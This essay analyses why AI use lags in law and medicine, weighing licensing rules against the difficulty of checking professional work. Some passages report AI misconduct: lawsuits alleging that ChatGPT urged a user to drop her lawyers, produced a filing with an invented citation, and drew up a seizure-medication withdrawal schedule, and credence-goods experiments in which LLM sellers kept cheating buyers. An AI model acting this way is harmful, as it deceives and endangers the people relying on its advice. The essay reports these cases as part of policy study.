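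Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, give an example from debt collection. More than 70% of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York created a tick-box form for responding, but one box asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches" (the defence that the other side waited too long). A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). It won, but an appeals court threw out the order. If trained volunteers can't safely explain the form, a company whose chatbot does so takes a considerable risk. LegalZoom, which automates legal documents, has faced UPL lawsuits for years.

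A federal court in Illinois is considering whether these laws apply to a general chatbot. Kalish (2026) describes the case in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to the insurer, ChatGPT encouraged her to dismiss her lawyers and then wrote more than 60 filings for her, one with an invented citation. The insurer is suing OpenAI under a UPL statute from the 1800s that was aimed at unlicensed individuals. It did not rely on a 1917 Illinois statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, although that statute looks like a better fit.

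Dela Torre herself did nothing unlicensed, because UPL laws exempt people who represent themselves. The laws therefore burden suppliers of legal advice much more than users, and so far they have not stopped the large chatbots from answering legal questions. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves.

Medicine has comparable disputes. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off her seizure medication. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes a bill that would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The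 bill covers law and many other licensed professions.

Licences also affect who gets paid. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would license AI companies as healthcare providers. An accompanying memo argues that an AI service cannot be reimbursed without a licence, so developers must either charge patients directly or sell to existing providers, who use the software to assist their own decisions. On this account, AI is used as an assistant in medicine partly because insurers will not reimburse it as a provider.

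Ownership rules are a less direct barrier. Most states bar people who aren't lawyers from owning part of a law firm or sharing its fees. A software company therefore can't buy a firm, rebuild it around AI and keep the profits, and the firm can't sell shares to pay for the rebuilding. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of lawyers serving individuals and small businesses, in which the average lawyer collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. Finding clients, administration and chasing bills took up much of the rest. A large company with central billing and marketing could do this work far more cheaply, with or without AI, but most states don't allow one. Many states also restrict corporate ownership of medical practices, although investors often get around this by owning a separate company that manages the practice.

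Licensing may be more rigid in law than in medicine. In *Law Jobs*, Taylor Poppe reports that between 1880 and 1990 the number of medical occupations listed in the US census grew from four to 25, including several grades of nurse and many kinds of therapist. Legal occupations grew from one, lawyers, to two, lawyers and judges. Because medicine has several levels of licence, an AI might help a nurse practitioner do work that once needed a doctor. In law, most tasks still belong to one profession with one licence. Taylor Poppe attributes part of this to rules on the unauthorized practice of law and fee sharing, but adds that disruption has been limited even in the states that relaxed their rules most, which suggests that the rules are not the only obstacle.

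### Three bottlenecks in legal services

Curl and colleagues ask whether AI will help clients get the results they want for less money, which is a slightly different question from why progress lags. They conclude that it won't by default. Regulation, which covers the rules on unauthorized practice of law and ownership, is only one of the three bottlenecks they describe, along with adversarial dynamics and human involvement.

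Adversarial dynamics arise because each client wants to beat the other side, so a good brief is worth less if the opponent's brief improves too. Suppose a motion costs $10,000 to prepare and each side files five, so each client pays $50,000. If AI halves the price of a motion and one side uses the savings to file ten, the other side will probably have to match it, and both clients will again pay $50,000 for roughly the same chance of winning. Curl and colleagues argue that something similar happened when documents in lawsuits became digital. They also note that merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, although some of the extra pages may deal with new risks.

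If AI makes legal work almost free, human involvement becomes the limit. People still have to understand contracts before signing them, and judges still have to decide cases. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's estimate that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Arbel also calculates that moving all US spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could hand more decisions to assistants or to AI, but Curl and colleagues think people should keep deciding cases, and they acknowledge that this is a value judgement.

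The adversarial bottleneck is not explained by either missing ground truth or institutional barriers. Even with no licensing rules and a perfect, instant test of a brief's quality, two opponents would still compete to write the better brief, and legal costs might not fall at all. But this competition also gives lawyers more reason to use AI, since nobody wants to fall behind. It can therefore explain why clients see little benefit, but not why adoption is low.

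Curl and colleagues also give the ground-truth view some support. They describe legal services as credence goods, whose quality a buyer can't judge well even afterwards. A client who wins may not know whether the lawyer helped or hurt the case. They then write that none of the market's problems are intrinsic to legal services, because the problems come from choices about procedure, pricing and governance. That is convincing for ownership rules but much less so for the difficulty of judging quality, because no reform would reveal what would have happened with a different lawyer.

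### Laws that require a person

Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, extends the argument well beyond law and medicine. Rinehart estimates that around a fifth of US jobs need formal certification, but licences are only one way in which the law requires a human. It may also require:

- a person to be present, as with the two crew members on a US freight train;
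- a person to make the decision that counts, as when a doctor has to give the final diagnosis after an AI has summarised all the evidence;
- a person to be in control of a machine, as with the pilots of a largely automated flight;
- a person to take responsibility, as when company officers certify their firm's regulatory filings.

Each of these rules would remain in place however much AI improved. Rinehart criticizes Mark Zuckerberg's idea that everyone could have a superintelligent lawyer, arguing that such a lawyer would be of limited use if a human lawyer still had to file the motion. Rinehart also cites research finding that lawyers' advantage in court comes more from knowing procedures and people than from knowing the law in the abstract.

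The list shows that such rules are common but not how much use of AI they prevent. Pilots rely on automation for most of a flight, yet the law still requires them to be there, so requiring a person does not rule out nearly complete adoption. The rule about who files a motion also restricts less than Rinehart suggests, because people may file their own motions, and many now do so with a chatbot's help. The argument is strongest for autonomous use of AI.

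### Objections and replies

One objection to this view is that licensed professionals are already allowed to use AI. A doctor needs nobody's permission to ask a model for a second opinion, and the American Medical Association describes a Texas law that expressly lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they stay within their licence and tell the patient. If licensing were the main barrier, doctors and lawyers should be using AI for everything short of letting it sign off in their place. But the average physician uses it for only 2.3 purposes, according to *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026).

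Defenders of the institutional view can reply that signing the work affects the whole job, because professionals who answer for every word have to read every word. AI therefore saves them little time on tasks that are slow to check. Defenders can also point out that counting users exaggerates adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The first reply is good, but it depends on checking being slow, which is the ground-truth view's point. A lawyer with a fast and reliable test for a good contract could sign many a day without much worry.

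Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay also complicates this view. They write that sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to evaluate, while preparing legal filings is not, because reasonable people can disagree about strategy. They add that the tasks that are hardest to evaluate are also the ones whose automation would change the profession most. This sounds much like Wei's verifier's law, but Wei is concerned with whether a model can learn a task, and Narayanan and Kapoor with whether a benchmark can show that it has. They think the only sure way to find out is to build a product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions, and institutions decide how quickly that can happen.

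I think this reply only partly succeeds, because a developer who can't tell good filings from bad ones in a test will also struggle to tell them apart in training.

The reply is more convincing about adoption, because hospitals and law firms would need realistic trials before relying on a model even if it had learned the task perfectly.

Critics also point out that rules can change quickly and so would poorly explain a lasting lag. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and Tanner reports that governors had signed 33 by the end of July. But many of the changes tighten the rules. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurance coverage decisions, and the American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2026 against letting AI replace physicians' review of such decisions.

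Attempts to loosen the rules have met more resistance. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a federal bill that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it. The House sent the bill to a committee in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions of the Cicero Institute's bill in 2026 and that neither passed. The latest version would grant a provisional licence automatically if the state took longer than 90 days to decide. It would also protect the physician each company names as medical director from automatic liability for the AI's output.

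The American Medical Association has proposed a narrower plan. Its October 2026 framework would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function without licensing it to practise medicine, and its liability brief would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Whether legislatures enact either plan depends a good deal on professional associations, whose members have an interest in protecting both their patients and their incomes.

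### What the view predicts if models improve and the rules do not

The institutional view implies two predictions if models become much better over the next two years and the law does not change. Their scores on legal and medical tests should rise about as fast as their scores in other fields, except on tasks that depend on private records. Autonomous use in licensed work should stay close to zero, because a model cannot legally sign off on that work, however well it scores.

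Adoption should keep growing, but the time professionals save should level off. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write a letter and three minutes to check a draft, AI can save at most seven minutes, however good the draft is. The gap between what models could do and what people use them for should therefore widen, especially for routine tasks that need a signature, such as renewals.

Professionals might also stop checking carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person has to approve every action, the approval often becomes a formality, or a less safe competitor that skips the approval step wins. A doctor who has seen a thousand correct drafts may spend ten seconds on the next one. The AI would then in practice be working alone, with the doctor still liable for its mistakes.

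If this view is right, AI use should also shift to areas where the rules don't apply. More people would represent themselves in court with a chatbot's help and ask it about their symptoms before, or instead of, seeing a doctor. Companies would describe their products as information or wellness tools to avoid licensing laws. If a state or country relaxed its rules, autonomous use there should rise soon afterwards, with the same models already available elsewhere.

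## The view that the two causes are one problem

An explanation that stops at the rules leaves out why medicine and law have them and programming doesn't. One answer is that the rules exist because patients and clients can't check the work. Missing ground truth and institutional friction would then be largely one problem. The argument has four steps:

1. Patients and clients can't judge the quality of the service they buy, often even afterwards.
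2. When buyers can't judge quality, careless sellers can undercut careful ones, and average quality falls.
3. Governments and professions set up licensing and liability to make up for the missing check.
4. Much of the friction that now slows AI is therefore a result of low verifiability.

Economists worked out most of this decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### Services that buyers can't judge

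*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1963), gives the classic account. People learn about most products by buying them repeatedly, but a patient with a severe illness can't learn this way. Recovery is also hard to predict, and the doctor knows far more than the patient about what each treatment is likely to do.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services like this credence goods. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it, but the buyer of a credence good may never learn whether it was the right thing to buy. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses the example of a car mechanic, who can replace parts that were fine, do too little to fix the car, or charge for a filter that nobody changed. Doctors and lawyers have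 similar opportunities. Curl and colleagues note that even other lawyers find it hard to tell whether a lawyer did a good job, so clients rely on signs such as the prestige of the lawyer's law school.

The argument has a gap, because a credence good is one that the buyer can't judge, whereas ground truth is missing only if nobody can judge. Darby and Karni's own example of a credence good is the removal of an appendix, which a pathologist can check even though the patient can't. Settlement advice is also a credence good, but nobody can check it that way, so AI developers have ground truth only for the appendix removal.

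### Why quality falls when buyers can't check it

Suppose half of a town's lawyers are careful and half are careless. Careful work on a dispute is worth $3,000 to the client and costs the lawyer $2,400 in time. Careless work is worth $1,000 and costs $500. Clients who can't tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, $2,000. At that price careful lawyers lose $400 on every case, so they leave, and once clients realise this they will pay no more than $1,000. Economists call this a lemons market, after the slang for a bad used car. George Akerlof suggested the effect, and Leland showed in 1979 that it is a general feature of markets in which buyers know less than sellers.

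Real professionals have consciences and reputations, so the market need not collapse. Dulleck and colleagues tested what helps in an experiment with 936 people, built on a game that *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) later used to study AI sellers. In the game, a buyer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only the small problem, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer.

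A selfish seller will always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Buyers expect this, so they expect to gain only 5 on average, and competition pushes the price down to 3. Each buyer earns 2 and each seller 1, for a total of 12 in a market with four buyers. If sellers had to solve the problem, the total would be 24, so in theory the missing check halves the market's total value.

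Dulleck and colleagues compared several remedies. Liability, which in the game required sellers to give a treatment that worked, made a very large difference. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received, but not whether they had needed it, made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often gave too little treatment.

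Erlei ran a one-round version in which the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the prices and chose the treatments. When sellers were not liable, human buyers were generally less willing to approach AI sellers than human ones, and when AI models played both sides, no buyer approached any seller. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, also found that one-round markets with GPT-5.1 mostly failed unless sellers were liable or were instructed to maximise everyone's total earnings. Over 16 rounds, low prices drew most buyers into the market, but sellers without instructions to care about others kept cheating them.

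These results count against the simplest institutional view, that liability only slows AI down. If buyers trust an AI service more when someone is liable for its mistakes, removing liability could reduce adoption.

However, the game overstates how well liability works because it enforces the rule perfectly and at no cost. A real patient has to prove negligence, which Erlei and Meub point out is often impossible. Liability therefore works worst for the services that are hardest to check, where buyers need it most.

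### Licences as a substitute for a check

Arrow thought society had responded to uncertainty about medical treatment with strict requirements for entering the profession. Because patients can't judge the treatment themselves, the state vets the people who provide it. A licence is a rather crude substitute for checking the treatment, because it shows that a doctor once completed the training, not that today's diagnosis is right.

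This may explain why licensing fits AI badly. A doctor who passed the exams has also spent years treating patients under supervision, and regulators have long experience of what that training is worth. An AI model can pass the same exams without that training, and nobody yet knows how well its scores predict its behaviour with unusual patients. If regulators could test the output directly, they would have less need to consider its source.

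Licensing is also only one option. Arrow noted that a state could instead do nothing, or certify practitioners and leave uncertified people free to work. Leland found that minimum standards can make people better off in some markets, but that a profession setting its own standards will probably set them too high. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that lemons markets are common but concluded that this alone doesn't justify licensing.

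### How the rules make the work harder to check

Institutional barriers probably also make ground truth scarcer. Malpractice claims often end in confidential settlements, so the cases that would show which treatment or advice went wrong never reach the public record. Doctors who fear a lawsuit have a reason to write less frankly about their mistakes. US federal law protects some error reports from use in court by keeping them confidential, which also keeps them from AI developers. Privacy rules add to the cost of linking records, so a hospital may never learn that a patient it sent home was admitted elsewhere a week later.

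Malpractice law can also make the records less informative, because it favours the usual treatment. If nearly every doctor gives the same treatment, the records contain few patients who received a different one, so it is hard to learn whether another would have worked better. *Needs and Licenses*, an article in the *AEI Journal on Government and Society*, argues that licensing can itself cause misdiagnosis and overprescription. If so, a model trained on licensed professionals' decisions will copy some of those errors.

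The two causes are most directly linked in autonomous use. As long as a doctor must approve every prescription, nobody collects evidence on how an AI performs without a doctor's approval, and regulators who want that evidence before changing the rule will wait indefinitely.

It's hard to say how large any of these effects is. Some of the data would be missing even without the rules, since hospitals buy incompatible software and law firms hide their failures for commercial reasons. Still, the effects together suggest a loop in which work that is hard to check attracts rules, and the rules then restrict some of the data that would make it easier to check.

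### Whether licensing follows verifiability

Licensing only loosely follows whether buyers can judge the work. If it only made up for missing checks, licences would be common where buyers can't judge the work and rare where they can.

| | Licence required | No licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer can usually judge the result | Shampooing hair, in some states | Cooking restaurant meals |
| Buyer often can't judge the result | Medicine, law | Writing software |

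Software is an awkward case for the theory. Dulleck and colleagues list it among their prime examples of credence goods, because customers can't tell whether they needed what the programmer sold them, yet anyone may write it. Defenders could fairly reply that other programmers can check the code and that most faults are easy to repair, but the theory then depends on how much harm errors do as well as on who can check the work.

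Who writes the rules may explain some of the untidiness. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, counted 1,790 state licensing boards, which decide who may enter an occupation. The law requires a majority of active licence holders on 1,515 of these boards (85%). The count leaves out state bar associations, which no state statute created, so it understates how far lawyers regulate themselves. Slivinski (2022), in *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a report for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns against licensing rules, adds that in dozens of states the governor must choose board members from a list drawn up by the profession's association.

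The economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets argued in 1945 that restrictive licensing reduces the number of practitioners and so raises prices. It is harder to tell whether customers get better work in return. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, used an unusually good measure, the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. The National Bureau of Economic Research describes an earlier version of the study in *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997). Kleiner and Kudrle graded each state by the pass rate on its dental exam and by whether it accepted dentists licensed elsewhere. Recruits from the strictest states had no better teeth than recruits from the most lenient. Going from the least to the most restrictive licensing raised dental prices by 14 to 16%, and dentists in strict states earned 10%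 more.

The study compares strict licensing with lenient licensing, so it can't show what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry. It does suggest that stricter rules, at least in dentistry, protect dentists' incomes more than patients' teeth. Other evidence is mixed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) describes a review of 19 studies, conducted by the Mercatus Center, which generally favours deregulation. Three studies found that licensing improved results for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral.

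Allensworth later attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people for a book, *The Licensing Racket*. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, Allensworth found that boards keep out competitors but often protect the careers of dangerous practitioners. This is a more serious problem for the one-problem view than high prices are, because if a licence is meant to replace a check on quality, removing bad doctors should be the board's main job. Even so, Allensworth thinks licensing makes sense for dangerous work that requires professional judgement, which describes medicine and much of law.

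Vaheesan and Pasquale, in *The Politics of Professionalism*, defend licensing more broadly. They think critics generalise from silly examples such as palm readers, and that lower wages for nurses might raise hospitals' profits without lowering patients' bills. They also point to harm to third parties, such as neighbours whose flats are damaged by an unlicensed plumber's leaking pipes, and to the bargaining power that licences give workers. These are serious reasons to keep some licences, but they weaken the claim that licensing is a response to unverifiability. A perfect test of a plumber's work would not help the neighbours if the landlord ignored it, and workers would want bargaining power however easy their work was to check.

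Arrow rejected the idea that doctors had imposed licensing to raise their own incomes, because a restriction on that scale needs public support. He seems right about why medical licensing exists, and Leland's result helps explain why it is so strict. Patients want some kind of rule because they can't judge treatment themselves, and the profession then has a large say in how strict the rule is. If AI became easy to check, the demand for a rule would shrink, but the profession's influence over it would remain.

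### What a cheap check would change

If there were a cheap and reliable way to test whether an AI's medical or legal advice was sound, regulators could certify systems by their results, insurers could price the risk, and patients would have less reason to insist on a doctor's signature. Arrow thought that the choice between licensing, certification and doing nothing should depend on how hard it is for buyers to choose unaided and how bad the consequences of a mistake are. The test would make it easier for buyers to choose, but it would not make a mistake any less harmful to the patient, even if mistakes were known to be rare.

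Experience suggests that rules outlast the reasons for them. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth recalls that medical boards resisted video appointments as unsafe until the pandemic made that argument hard to defend. The boards then let doctors do more remotely, but doctors still need a licence in the patient's state. Allensworth also describes a Tennessee programmer who sold software that recognised faces on security cameras. The state's board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence, and competitors caught up during the months he lost. The board objected to his lack of a licence, so proving that the software worked would probably not have helped him.

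Repeal is rarer still. By the Cato Institute's account, *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. They included watchmakers in two states and egg candlers (people who inspect eggs by holding them up to a light) in Colorado. In about half the cases, attempts to bring the licence back soon followed.

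If the rules were relaxed first, anyone could sell AI legal advice while clients still couldn't judge it. Clients would probably choose by price, as the buyers did in Erlei and Meub's longer game, and careful companies would struggle to charge for their care. But relaxed rules would also produce records of what AI does on its own, and those records could eventually provide the missing way to check its work. Because each cause helps sustain the other, removing either would gradually weaken the other, and separate estimates of how much of the lag is due to each could add up to more than the whole.

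## How the two causes could be separated

A small invented example shows how separate estimates can add up to more than the whole. Suppose that a profession's use of AI depends on only two things:

use = share of the work that people can check cheaply × share that the rules allow

In programming, people can check 0.9 of the work and the rules allow 0.9 of it, so use is the product, 0.81. In law, the shares are 0.5 and 0.4, so use is 0.20. The lag to explain is the difference, 0.61.

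### Why the order matters

If someone invented checks for legal work as good as those for code and the rules stayed the same, AI use in law would rise from 0.20 to 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), closing 0.16 of the original gap, or 26%. If legislatures had already relaxed the rules to programming's level, AI use in law would start at 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9). The same checks would then raise it to 0.81, closing 0.36 of the original gap, or 59%. The checks have a larger effect in the second case because the rules let AI do more of the work.

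| Order | Credit to checking | Credit to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Checking improves first | 0.16 (26%) | 0.45 (74%) |
| Rules relax first | 0.36 (59%) | 0.25 (41%) |
| Average of both orders | 0.26 (43%) | 0.35 (57%) |

Starting from law as it is, better checks alone would close 26% of the gap and relaxed rules alone would close 41%. The remaining 33% closes only if both change. A researcher who studied better checks in a state with relaxed rules would therefore credit checks with 59% of the lag, while one who studied relaxed rules in a field with good checks would credit the rules with 74%. Both would be correct, but their figures add up to 133% because each includes the 33% that depends on both changes.

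The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint gain among partners. It averages each partner's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. It divides credit fairly, but it isn't a forecast, because no single reform would close 43% of the gap.

The answer also depends on the formula. Suppose use equals the smaller of the two shares instead of their product. Programming's use is then 0.9 and law's is 0.4, a gap of 0.5. Better checks alone don't increase law's use, because the rules still limit it to 0.4. Relaxing the rules alone raises it to 0.5, which closes 0.1 (20%) of the gap, and better checks can then close the other 0.4 (80%). Averaged over the two orders, better checks get 40% of the credit, almost the same as before, but the practical advice is different. A legal technology company that builds a better check sees some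 benefit immediately under the product formula, but under the smaller-share formula it sees none until the rules change.

Which formula is more accurate depends on whether the rules restrict the same tasks that are hard to check. Take 100 legal tasks, of which people can check 50 and the rules allow 40. If the rules restrict tasks regardless of how easy they are to check, about 20 tasks are both checkable and allowed, which matches the product formula. If the rules allow only checkable tasks, all 40 are both, which matches the smaller-share formula. The result should be close to this if the two causes are one problem, meaning the rules exist because people can't check the work. In the worst case, all 40 allowed tasks are uncheckable and AI does nothing useful. So researchers need to know whether each task is checkable and whether it is allowed, not just the two shares for the whole profession.

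### Rating each task for difficulty and rules

The fullest attempt so far comes from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*. They divided the tasks in O\*NET into 23,850 pairs of a task and an activity, across 923 occupations. Three language models rated each pair from 0 to 4 on three scales:

- Cognitive complexity runs from work that needs no instructions to the discovery of new methods.
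- Deployment difficulty runs from purely digital work to fast physical work that a robot would have to do in real time.
- Regulatory restriction runs from no rule, through customers' preferences, professional standards and statutes, to acts that need a person by definition, such as sworn testimony.

When the models gave different ratings, they read each other's reasoning and rated the pair again, and the majority rating was final. All ratings were based on what it would take for AI to halve the time a worker spends on the task.

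Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga find that 40.2% of US labour time is open to AI, meaning the work is digital, needs no more than ordinary judgement and faces no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards restrict 11.5% of labour time, statutes 8.0%, and the need for a person 0.1%, a total of 19.6%.

AI could not yet do all of the 19.6% if the rules disappeared, because much of it is physical or highly expert work. Repealing every rule today would raise the open share by only 4.5 points, to 44.7%. If models and robots could already do all the work, the same repeal would add the full 19.6 points. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, which shows the ordering problem in real data. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga conclude that licensing reform would open little work to AI. That follows from their figures for today but will become less true as models improve.

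Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give examples for law and medicine but no totals. They describe a "thin chokepoint", where the licence restricts a few acts and leaves the surrounding work open. A nurse needs a licence to administer controlled drugs, but no rule stops AI from helping with vital signs, records or checks for drug interactions. A chiropractor's diagnosis splits into taking a history, where the only barrier is patients' expectations, and examining the patient and naming the condition, which statutes restrict. In law, the restricted tasks are mostly formal determinations and sign-offs.

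Some legal ratings are too pessimistic because O\*NET is out of date. It describes paralegals filing documents with court clerks. The models rated this as physical work, but many courts now require electronic filing.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect customers' preference for a human to last one to three years where AI is much cheaper, professional standards three to five years, and statutes five to 15. They expect acts that need a person to keep needing one for 20 years or more. By comparison, they cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every three months. The ranges for rules are rough guesses, since they seem to be based on the usual pace of professional bodies and legislatures, not on a count of past reforms. If they are even roughly right, rules will account for more of the lag each year.

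### What the ratings leave out

None of the three scales measures verifiability, which is the most serious problem for separating the causes. The cognitive scale captures some of it by accident, because one test for whether a task needs judgement is whether two workers would produce the same output. That is close to Wei's condition that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. A task can therefore score as difficult partly because it has no agreed answer.

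But a task's difficulty often doesn't match how hard it is to check. Research mathematics is extremely difficult but fairly easy to check. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that models went from solving under 2% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers, to 50% of its main tiers in 16 months. They rate drafting a legal brief at the same level of difficulty, expert synthesis. A single scale implies that AI should reach both at about the same time, whereas the ground-truth view implies that the mathematics should come much sooner.

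They tried a related scale, for how bad the consequences of failure would be, but dropped it, partly because they thought that the difficulty of checking work mattered more for the speed of adoption and that this difficulty changes as professions build better tools. They point out that software is easy to check because programmers spent decades writing tests. Such changes are a good reason to measure the difficulty of checking repeatedly, but not to leave it out, since rules and physical barriers also change and both have a scale.

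The omission affects Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's explanation of why use trails feasibility, which attributes the whole gap to deployment difficulty and regulation. By their own ratings, 84% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are digital and within AI's reach, and few of those jobs require a licence. Yet observed use in Anthropic's data is only 33%. Something else must explain most of that gap, perhaps habit, the effort of checking, or the fact that assisted work is given half weight in the data.

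Their question about rules also makes licensing look like a weak barrier, because they ask whether a rule stops a licensed professional from using AI, not whether AI may act without one. A doctor who uses AI to help read a scan is still making the diagnosis, so the licensing statute doesn't count as a barrier. That is reasonable for adoption, but the same statute is close to an absolute barrier to autonomous use, and counting it would move many more medical and legal tasks to the top of the scale. Even on the narrower question, the models disagreed about how many tasks were restricted, with shares ranging from 11% to 44% across the same 18 occupations.

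The chokepoint is also thin only if checking is fast, since whoever signs the work has to read it first.

### Other attempts at measurement

Dominski and colleagues include expert judgement in their scores but combine it with legal authority. They broke 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and asked three language models to rate each one at four stages of AI, from older machine learning to agents. The score for a task is

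exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) ÷ 3

where A is the percentage of time AI could save, B is the percentage of the task it could complete alone, and C is the percentage on which people keep an advantage. A subtask counts towards C if it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement.

Suppose a legal task has A = 60, B = 30 and C = 60, for a score of 43. If C falls to 30, the score rises to 53, whether C fell because a legislature removed the need for legal authority or because someone found a reliable test that replaces expert judgement. Nobody could tell from the score which had happened.

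Rules also affect the score in other ways. The models rated A and B twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organisational constraints, and the score uses the second answer. The models were also told that AI agents cannot replace tasks requiring a licence or legal authority, so a low score for a licensed occupation might show only that they followed this description. The difference between the two answers would be more informative, though it would still mix regulation with cost and organisational constraints.

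The scores predict adoption fairly well. The rise in an occupation's score between older machine learning and agents accounts for 51% of the variation in reported use, and the rise between chatbots and reasoning models accounts for 60%. The 2023 ratings, which did not account for legal barriers, do about as well, so including those barriers doesn't seem to have made it much easier to predict who uses AI. This is weak evidence, because the two measures differ in many other ways, but it's what one would expect if licensing mainly limits autonomous use.

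*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), a theoretical paper on contract law, directly rates verifiability by occupation. Each rating is the chance that someone can trace and prove the fault after AI-assisted work fails. Audit gets 0.85, software 0.80, radiology 0.70, legal research 0.50 and social work 0.25. Bauer set these values by judgement, and they measure something narrower than Wei's conditions. For example, a citation is easy to check, but it's hard to prove that bad advice caused a client's loss. A single number per occupation also hides large differences between its tasks.

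The paper is more useful for showing how a rule and a lack of verifiability can combine. Suppose bad legal advice costs a client €10,000 and the client has a 50% chance of proving the fault. The lawyer would have to promise €20,000 in damages for the client to expect full compensation. The figure is €12,500 for software and €40,000 for social work. Bauer assumes that American courts will enforce no more than the actual loss and that English courts will accept about three times as much. An English legal researcher could then lawfully make the promise, if the firm could afford it, but a social worker could not. The same English rule is therefore an obstacle only where fault is hard enough to prove.

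*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to adding the missing scale. It scores 19,265 tasks on how much they involve carrying out work rather than evaluating it, and separately on AI's ability to do them. Within cognitive occupations the two scores are only moderately related, so the first adds new information. But the evidence that it interacts with AI adoption is weak. Occupations heavy in execution shrank faster in high-adoption sectors under one measure of adoption but not under another. The score also measures how much evaluation a job involves, not how easy that evaluation is.

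All of these ratings depend on the model that does the rating. For *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two versions of Claude rated how far people could delegate 18,796 tasks to AI agents. They mostly agreed on which tasks were easier to delegate, but the headline share was 51.4% with one model and 35.3% with the other. Each model usually repeated its own answers when asked again, so the gap arises because one model consistently rates tasks as easier to delegate, not because of chance. This 16-point gap is larger than many of the effects researchers want to measure, including the 4.5-point effect of repealing the rules today in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's figures.

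### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Most discussions compare law with programming, which can't separate the two causes because the fields differ in both. Researchers also need tasks that are easy to check but tightly regulated, such as drug refills, and tasks that are hard to check but need no licence, such as advice on business strategy. The table shows the predicted use in each case under the two formulas, with the same invented shares as before.

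| Task | Checkable share | Allowed share | Use if the shares multiply | Use if the smaller share decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Drug refills | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Business strategy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Settlement advice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two formulas give similar results in the refill and strategy rows but not in the settlement row. AI use should be much lower for settlement advice than for refills if the shares multiply, but about the same for both if the smaller share decides. Real figures for all four kinds of task would show which formula fits better and how much each cause matters.

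Researchers could get such evidence by comparing one task under different rules, comparing different tasks under one set of rules, or observing what happens after one of the causes changes. In each case they should track performance, adoption and autonomous use separately, since the two causes may affect them differently. The next table lists the results expected under each view.

| Comparison | Missing ground truth | Institutional barriers | One problem |
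|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, strict and loose rules | Use differs little | Autonomous use is much higher under loose rules | Use is higher mainly where someone guarantees the result |
| Same rules, easy and hard tasks to check | AI performs better on the easy tasks, and professionals use it more for them | Performance and use differ little | Use is higher for the easy tasks, and exceptions to the rules appear there first |
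| A cheap check arrives, rules unchanged | Performance and adoption rise | Performance may rise, but autonomous use stays near zero | Performance and adoption rise, and the rules loosen years later |
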